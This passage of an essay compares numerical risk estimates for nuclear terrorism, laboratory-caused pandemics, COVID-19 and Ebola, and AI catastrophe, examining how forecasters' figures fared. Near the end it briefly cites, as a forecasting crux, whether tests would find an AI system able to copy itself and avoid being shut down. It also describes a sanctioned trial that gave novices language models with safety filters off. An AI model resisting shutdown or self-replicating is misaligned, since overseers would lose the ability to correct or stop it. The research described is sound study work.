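Repeated attempts therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Even a hundred attempts would bring Mueller's more generous estimate to 1 in 10,000. Mueller's calculation follows only the route he considers most likely, while Bunn's model includes four. The number of routes matters in principle, since a group that finds one blocked can try another, but the four routes add little in Bunn's model because each attempt uses only one.

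Most of the gap comes from the number of steps and the odds at each. Bunn's estimate has three steps after an attempt begins, with chances of 20%, 40% and 70%. A group facing twenty barriers would need an average chance of 87% of passing each one to match Bunn's result. The disagreement is therefore about whether a typical barrier stops one group in eight or at least one in two. Lowering the chance of passing each of the twenty barriers from one in two to one in three makes success 3,300 times less likely, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which of those chances is right.

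Mueller's calculation can also be criticized for the multiple-stage fallacy, because it treats the barriers as nearly independent. A group that has overcome ten of them is probably well organized, well funded and good at keeping secrets, so it should have better than even odds at the eleventh. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have a 50% chance at each barrier and the other has a 90% chance. The average chance at the first barrier is still only 50.4%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group overcomes all twenty rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 800, almost entirely because of the one capable group.

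Mueller accepts that some barriers are related, but replies that even if the estimate of 1 in 3.5 billion is a thousand times too low, the chance is still only 1 in 3.5 million. The example shows that the correction could be about that large. It doesn't show that any group has a 90% chance at every barrier, and Mueller's reasons for doubting this don't depend on the multiplication. He also argues that failed attempts would expose weaknesses for defenders to fix, making later attempts harder.

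### Whether to give a number at all

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, conclude from such disagreements that numerical estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are misleading. They call it a *virtual risk*, meaning that there is too little relevant data to assign it a meaningful probability, and compare it to an invasion by hostile aliens. They object, for example, that Bunn's figures for the black market are based on the experience of two groups, neither of which obtained any material.

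They also say that experts' estimates of the yearly probability differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from more than 1 in 2 to 1 in 3 billion. But the first figure is Allison's forecast for a decade, and the second is Mueller's estimate for a single attempt. Converting both to yearly figures, with Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year, gives about 7% and 1 in 5.8 billion, which still differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. With Mueller's more generous assumption, the gap shrinks to five.

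Mistakes like this are easy to make when estimates don't specify the same event and period. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) includes the time horizon among the basic questions of a risk analysis, and notes that severity can range from one small weapon on a battlefield to the destruction of several large cities. All of these counted as a nuclear attack in Lugar's question.

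The comparison with aliens seems too strong, because records of nuclear thefts and of terrorists trying to buy material provide some evidence about the early steps. There is almost no data on the later steps. Downes and Hobbs themselves think models like Bunn's can help organize a discussion and locate disagreements. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, similarly asks whether studying the risk of nuclear war could help policymakers even if it never produces a precise figure. Bunn's and Mueller's calculations are useful in this more modest way, because they show that the number of attempts matters far less to the dispute than the difficulty of each one.

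### Attackers who change their plans

Downes and Hobbs also object to any model that gives attackers fixed probabilities, because terrorists, unlike the parts of a nuclear reactor, respond to defenses. After airports installed metal detectors, there were fewer hijackings but more hostage-takings and assassinations.

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment used event trees to compare the risks from 28 biological agents. A central problem was that it treated attackers' choices as chance events, with probabilities supplied by experts. In 2008 a National Research Council committee reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. The committee argued, in a passage that Downes and Hobbs quote, that these probabilities "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". It advised the department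 to correct this and other faults before basing decisions on the assessment.

An estimate can mislead if it treats an attacker's choices as fixed. Suppose a criminal plans to attack a firm by one of two routes. Route A would cost the firm £1 million and route B £800,000, and experts think there is an 80% chance that the criminal will choose A. The expected loss is £960,000. A new defense would cut the loss from route A to £200,000.

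| Assumption about the criminal | Expected loss with the defense | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Still has an 80% chance of choosing A | £320,000 | £640,000 |
| Sees the defense and switches to B | £800,000 | £160,000 |

If the defense costs £300,000, the firm should buy it in the first case but not in the second. The error could also go the other way, because a criminal who finds both routes too difficult may give up.

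An analyst can instead try to predict an attacker's choice by working out which option the attacker would prefer after seeing each defense. That requires assumptions about what attackers want and know, which are also hard to check. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues reviewed the dispute and argued that no single method is likely to be enough for terrorism. Event trees can still help set out the possible attacks, but to compare defenses, experts would at least have to re-estimate attackers' choices for each one.

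### Intelligence forecasts

Security analysts do much better on questions whose answers soon become known. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from classified Canadian intelligence reports written over about six years. The analysts were well calibrated and good at separating events that would happen from those that would not. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, and analysts did better on easier questions.

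The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on the forecasts that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes had enough results to measure the error and correct much of it by adjusting the probabilities.

The Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team that identified the superforecasters, also had a large record to learn from. Its forecasts were part of the tournament data that showed how much vague language reduces accuracy, and they extended only about two and a half months ahead on average.

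These records support using numerical probabilities for political events over weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence for using them in forecasts about the next decade, and weaker still for an attack that has never happened. Lugar's ten-year nuclear question has produced only one result in two decades, so experience can't show whether the experts' estimates should be adjusted up or down.

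## How estimates have fared in public health

Researchers can check many forecasts about epidemics because epidemics happen often, but estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic are much harder to check. Two such estimates, from 2014 and 2015, used the same structure and some of the same data but differed by a factor of tens of millions.

### Could influenza research start a pandemic?

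In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread between mammals. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* explains that this caused alarm because H5N1, which does not spread easily from person to person, kills around 60% of people with known infections. Fouchier and others said such research could help scientists prepare for future pandemics. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

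Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied two numbers:

chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

The first number came from accident reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories handling dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four levels. Dividing the four infections by 2,044 laboratory-years gives 0.2% per laboratory-year. The second number, the chance of global spread, came from epidemic models and ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two numbers gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

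Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If a new one killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, it would cause 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million looks like a misprint for 20 million, which is what the paper's expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year requires.)

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could be too high or too low. Most of this influenza work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, which would lower the risk. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, because nobody had published a separate figure for level 3. The true infection rate at level 3 was therefore probably higher than 0.2%.

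### Fouchier's 33 billion years

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these figures did not account for the precautions at Erasmus. Workers there handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, work in pairs when handling animals, and receive a vaccine against H5N1. Anyone exposed gets an antiviral drug and goes into quarantine. Fouchier kept the two-part structure but lowered both parts, and concluded that an infection would spread to someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

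The table compares this with the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

| Change | Divides the risk by | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and counting per worker | 14 | Accident reports, with zero infections treated as "fewer than one" |
| Stricter containment | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination | 3 | Measured: about 65% efficacy against seasonal influenza in healthy adults |
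| Antiviral drug after exposure | 5 | Measured: about 80% efficacy when given early |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100 | Assumed, with some support from clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumed: at most one contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | Assumed, after weaker spread than ordinary influenza in ferrets |
| All together | 40 million | |

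The two measured efficacies together reduce the risk by a factor of only 14, while the four assumed numbers reduce it by a factor of 2 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective each precaution was, but regarded the assumed values as conservative. The vaccine figure may well be conservative, since tests showed high antibody levels in the laboratory's vaccinated staff.

The 14 in the first row has two sources. Replacing four infections with "fewer than one" divides the risk by 4. Counting per worker divides it by another 3.4, because Fouchier's laboratory had 10 people with access and the average laboratory in the CDC data had 34.

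### What zero infections can show

None of the infections reported to the CDC involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate of viral infections below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that a count of zero does not justify that bound. By the 3/n rule, 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection are compatible with a rate of up to 3/2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had started with.

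Even 0.15% is too low as an upper limit, because many of those laboratories may have handled only bacteria. If a quarter of the laboratory-years involved viruses, the limit would be 3/511, or about 0.6%.

The record still gives Fouchier some support. The CDC received reports of 11 infections across all biosafety levels, and none was viral. If viruses made up a quarter of the work and were as likely as bacteria to infect workers, the chance that none of the 11 would be viral is 0.75¹¹, or 4%. Virus laboratories may therefore be safer, or there may be few of them, or workers may mistake viral infections for something they caught at home. The published data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

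### Precautions that fail together

Fouchier multiplied the effects of the precautions as if they were independent, but the antiviral drug, quarantine and much of the reduction in shedding all depend on someone noticing the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, suggesting that workers often did not notice the failure.

If one dangerous exposure in ten goes unnoticed, and the drug, reduced shedding and quarantine have no effect in those cases, the three measures together divide the risk by about 10 instead of 50,000. That change alone reduces Fouchier's 33 billion years to about 7 million. Also using the 0.15% limit for the infection rate reduces it to about 650,000 years, with Fouchier's figures for containment, vaccination and transmissibility unchanged.

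An accident can also bypass the laboratory's precautions. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take special care. Fouchier later objected, correctly, that none of these incidents infected anyone, but they showed a route that the calculation left out.

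Lipsitch and Inglesby also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice. Many workers in the CDC data had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflects those measures. They considered the tenfold gain from containment arbitrary. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccination and treatment together would reduce a worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also thought the estimate needed the upward correction for model error that Ord and colleagues describe.

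They replied that the point about ferrets could reduce the benefits of the research as well as the risks. Scientists do these experiments partly to learn which mutations could make a bird virus dangerous to people. If only one in four of the viruses that spread between ferrets were also dangerous in humans, the risk would be a quarter as large, but three out of four warnings based on those mutations would be false alarms.

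### Klotz's calculation and Fouchier's concessions

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, objected to expressing the risk as a waiting time for one laboratory. If the chance of infection is P per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one infection among n laboratories in y years is

E = 1 − (1 − P)^(yn)

For 30 laboratories over ten years, E is 45% at the CDC rate of 0.2%. It is 5.8% at a tenth of that rate, and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate of one in a million. Klotz multiplied the 0.03% by a 10% chance of a pandemic and 140 million deaths, which gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year.

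That result uses Fouchier's estimate of the chance of infection but not the much lower estimate of the chance of spread, an omission Fouchier (2015) criticized in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. With Fouchier's highest value for spread, the 4,200 deaths would fall to about one. Fouchier also said that little more than a handful of laboratories did this research, not 30.

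In the same reply, Fouchier conceded that the tenfold gain from containment was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird viruses that laboratories might study, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus. He did not publish a new total, although removing the assumed gain from containment could alone raise the estimate by up to a factor of ten.

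The two sides also disagreed about history. *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), a commentary published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes Fouchier as saying that "scientific research has never triggered a virus pandemic". Some scientists think a 1977 influenza epidemic began with a laboratory or research accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, and that laboratories then had far weaker containment. If research did cause that epidemic, the historical rate is not zero, but it may be of little use in estimating the risk from a modern laboratory.

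Fouchier's strongest comparison was with natural pandemics, which have occurred about once every 30 years, a baseline risk of roughly 3% a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, six laboratories would add 0.06 to 0.6 percentage points a year. A natural pandemic would still be more likely than one from a laboratory, but the added risk would not be negligible.

### What later reviews concluded

To settle the matter, the US government commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The final report ran to 1,021 pages, but its main results compared the risks of different experiments without establishing how large any of those risks were.

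Ritterson and Casagrande, who co-wrote the assessment, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017) that the government had asked for absolute risks but the data did not exist. Human error contributed most to the risk. For example, they estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source with measurements of human error in biological laboratories, so they took most of their error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had.

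*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes an illustrative absolute estimate from a draft of the report. Gryphon's team knew of no infections in 100 laboratories, mostly studying seasonal influenza, over 20 years. It assumed that three had gone unrecorded, which is also the upper limit the 3/n rule gives when none are recorded. On that assumption, the 100 laboratories together might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz then adapted Gryphon's numbers to altered bird flu in more secure laboratories.

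| Estimate | Chance of infection per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Gryphon's illustration, seasonal influenza | 1 in 700 | 0.4% | 1 in 170,000 |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's numbers, altered bird flu | 1 in 22,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million |
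| Fouchier | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 0.003% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

The first two rows have nearly the same figure for infections, so almost all of the difference between them comes from the chance of spread. Gryphon split this into a 2% chance of a local outbreak and a 20% chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Klotz thinks the split is unnecessary and may have made the result 50 times too low, because other models give a 10% to 30% chance for the whole path from infection to pandemic. More accident reports would not resolve this disagreement about spread.

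Klotz also shows why a very low probability may not settle whether a laboratory is safe. If a pandemic would kill 90 million people, the probability of 1 in 5.6 million in the third row still means 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz argues that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many expected deaths.

In *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group of the US biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) did not settle on a probability either. Its draft found that only a small subset of the experiments was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead at all. It also recommended that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents. The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017, after introducing a new review process,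 according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

Experts still disagree about whether to attempt an absolute estimate. Casagrande told Undark that Gryphon's report had explained why it was a bad idea. Klotz thinks there is enough data, and has since put the chance that laboratories like Fouchier's will start a pandemic at 2.37% over five years. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who advised the biosecurity board, praised Gryphon's work as conscientious but called it "essentially unauditable" because it was so long and complex. The calculations by Fouchier and his critics were at least short enough for each side to find the other's weakest assumptions within weeks.

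Casagrande's team has since begun to measure how often people spill things or skip steps such as washing their hands. These measurements could replace some of the borrowed error rates, but they won't show how often exposed people ignore an order to stay at home.

### Forecasting COVID-19 in April 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare experts' estimates with what happened. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. Each person estimated what four quantities would be at the end of the year, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

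| Quantity | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Laypeople's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

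CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* reports averages of 44% for experts and 12% for laypeople, far below the 75% that good calibration requires. The most numerate quarter of the laypeople averaged only slightly more, 16%, so the experts' advantage probably did not come from general skill with numbers.

These results are not independent tests, because everyone was forecasting the same pandemic, and anyone who failed to foresee a large second wave was likely to get both deaths and infections wrong. The last three outcomes are also estimates, because nobody counted every infection. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media for an informal survey, and only 19 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. The study is therefore better evidence about the kind of expert a journalist might call than about official government advisers.

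Specialists could be overconfident too. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 American disease modellers in mid-March 2020. The group's 80% interval for reported US cases by 29 March ran from 10,500 to 81,500, but the actual number was 139,061. Their interval for US deaths by the end of 2020, from 195,000 to 1.2 million, was wide enough to include the actual number, 379,705. A range that wide is little use for planning hospital beds, but a government could have concluded from it that the pandemic was likely to be a major disaster.

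### Combining models and looking further ahead

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them into one. In an evaluation published in 2022, its researchers compared forecasts of weekly deaths through October 2021. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, although individual models sometimes beat it. About a third of the 27 models they evaluated in full did no better than a simple baseline that projected recent deaths forward.

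Combining models lets their separate errors partly cancel out, but it cannot remove an error they all share, such as omitting the arrival of a new variant.

The forecasts were also less accurate further ahead, with errors three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. A small mistake about how fast an epidemic is spreading produces larger errors over time. If a modeller thinks cases double every 7 days when they really double every 10, the forecast is 23% too high after one week and eight times the true number after ten. Epidemics also eventually slow down because people become immune or change their behavior, and it is hard to predict when they will slow.

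### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no further intervention or change in people's behavior. The CDC thought only about two in five cases were being reported, so it multiplied by 2.5 to get 1.4 million cases in total.

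By the end of the epidemic in 2016, health authorities had counted about 28,600 cases, of which about 24,800 were in Liberia and Sierra Leone. These counts cover only reported cases, so the fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which was about 22 times the count for those two countries. Using the larger projection, which included unreported cases, makes the estimate look more than fifty times too high.

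The projection depended on a condition that did not hold, so even that gap does not show that the projection was wrong. Foreign governments and aid groups built treatment centers, and communities adopted safer burials. Judging the CDC only on the 1.4 million also leaves out its other projection, that the epidemic would decline and end if about 70% of patients were in treatment centers or other settings where they were less likely to infect anyone.

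Forecasters can still be to blame when a conditional projection is wrong. They may have started from bad data, misjudged how fast the disease was spreading, or made an arithmetical mistake. Researchers can look for such errors by comparing the projection with what happened in the first weeks after its publication, or in places that help had not yet reached.

The condition can also be unrealistic. People rarely carry on as before while their neighbors die in growing numbers, and new cases in Liberia began to fall before most of the foreign-built treatment centers opened. This suggests that behavior was never likely to stay the same. The projection could still show how much was at stake, but it was a poor forecast.

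A forecast would also have needed a probability for the condition. For example, with a 5% chance of 1.4 million cases and a 95% chance of 60,000, the expected number would have been about 127,000.

The unmet condition also limits how much credit the projection deserves. If the epidemic had continued unchecked, the total might have been 1.4 million or 200,000, and nobody can observe which. The projection may have helped bring about the response that checked the epidemic, but the low final count is not evidence of that, because the count would also have been low if the projection had been badly exaggerated.

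Unmet conditions do not fully explain why Ebola forecasts were too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of published predictions were between 50% and 150% of the actual number of deaths. Even among seven best-case predictions, four were too high. British experts, by contrast, expected too few deaths from COVID-19. Scaling down experts' forecasts because of Ebola would therefore have made the COVID-19 forecasts worse, whereas wider ranges would have helped in both cases.

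## How estimates of AI risk have fared

Nobody can yet score an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% covers the period to 2070, and many others extend to 2100. But researchers can check forecasters' short-term predictions and test some of the assumptions behind the long-term figures.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The tournament had four stages, in which participants first made forecasts alone and later discussed them in teams. It rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

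Most of the medians in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the comments on it. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
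| Extinction caused by AI | About 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI. In relative terms, they disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much.

Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would forecast the same pattern. The worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

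The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The wording of the question may matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still be far larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

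The published intervals around these medians are easy to misread. For extinction from any cause, the top of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only twice the bottom, but the interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the median superforecaster's opinion, not how well superforecasters know the risk.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI progress. Three of the four asked about scores on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had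 assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, because all four reflect language models improving faster than people expected. Each outcome alone favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, and the four together probably don't favor them by much more than that.

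The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but both groups of experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

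Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

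The institute also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer the high estimates of extinction risk or the low ones. But the weak correlations don't show that skill is irrelevant to long-run forecasting, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations toward zero.

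### Underestimating capability and underestimating harm

The superforecasters gave low probabilities both to rapid AI progress and to extinction caused by AI. Their error about progress does not show that they were wrong about extinction, because extinction also depends on what the systems would try to do, what people would use them for, how well safeguards work and how hard it is to kill everyone.

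In a later study by the institute, skeptical participants' estimates of AI risk may have depended little on how capable they expected AI to become. These participants, most of them superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12%. They also gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If such a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, their figures imply a risk of about 0.13% if it arrives by then (0.12% / 0.9). Being certain of its arrival would therefore raise their estimate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

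Faster progress could still raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare and more years of exposure before 2100. The benchmark results give skeptics a reason to revise that part of their reasoning. But even a tenfold increase would put their estimate at 1.2%, far below the estimates of the people who worry most.

### Why 20% and 0.12% stayed apart

That later study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

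The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Argument explained little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

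Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species, a reference class similar to the one in the last row of the earlier table.

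The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. The institute gives an illustration of a useful one. A concerned person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be reassuring. If it is, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to her present one:

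0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The question expected to bring the sides closest together was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organization would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The institute suspects that no single question could narrow it much more, because people who agreed on such a question would already disagree less about the risk.

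The two sides were much closer on a longer and broader question. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The ratio between their estimates therefore falls from about 170 to 1.3. Part of that drop comes from the wider range of outcomes, but much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

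### Epidemic forecasts and a capability that came early

Forecasters have more evidence to draw on when the question is narrower. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the median expert's answers.

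| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most survey participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

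If a single forecaster with consistent beliefs had given both estimates, she should now put the risk at 1.5% instead of 0.3%, because the capability has arrived. Her overall estimate has to be an average of her estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. An overall 0.3% and a conditional 1.5% are therefore consistent only if she gave the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%).

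People's conditional forecasts may not be this reliable. The median expert thought a high AI test score was more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make influenza, even though the second could lead to an epidemic much more directly. Some experts may have treated the test score as a sign that AI would be advanced in other ways too.

Another panel's answers also cast doubt on the 1.5%. After o3 passed the test, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Because the panels were different, this doesn't show that anyone abandoned an earlier forecast, but the two surveys together give little support for a fivefold rise in risk.

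### A trial with 153 beginners

These forecasts depend partly on how much AI helps inexperienced people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Three "core tasks" modeled the main steps in producing a virus, though the trial used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models with the developers' safety filters turned off.

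The task-by-task rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, published by the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
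| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The difference on the main measure, completing all three core tasks, was not statistically significant. A gap like this could easily arise by chance if AI had no effect, but the result does not rule out an effect. Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so one or two lucky people could have reversed the result.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting beginners' chances of success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling them.

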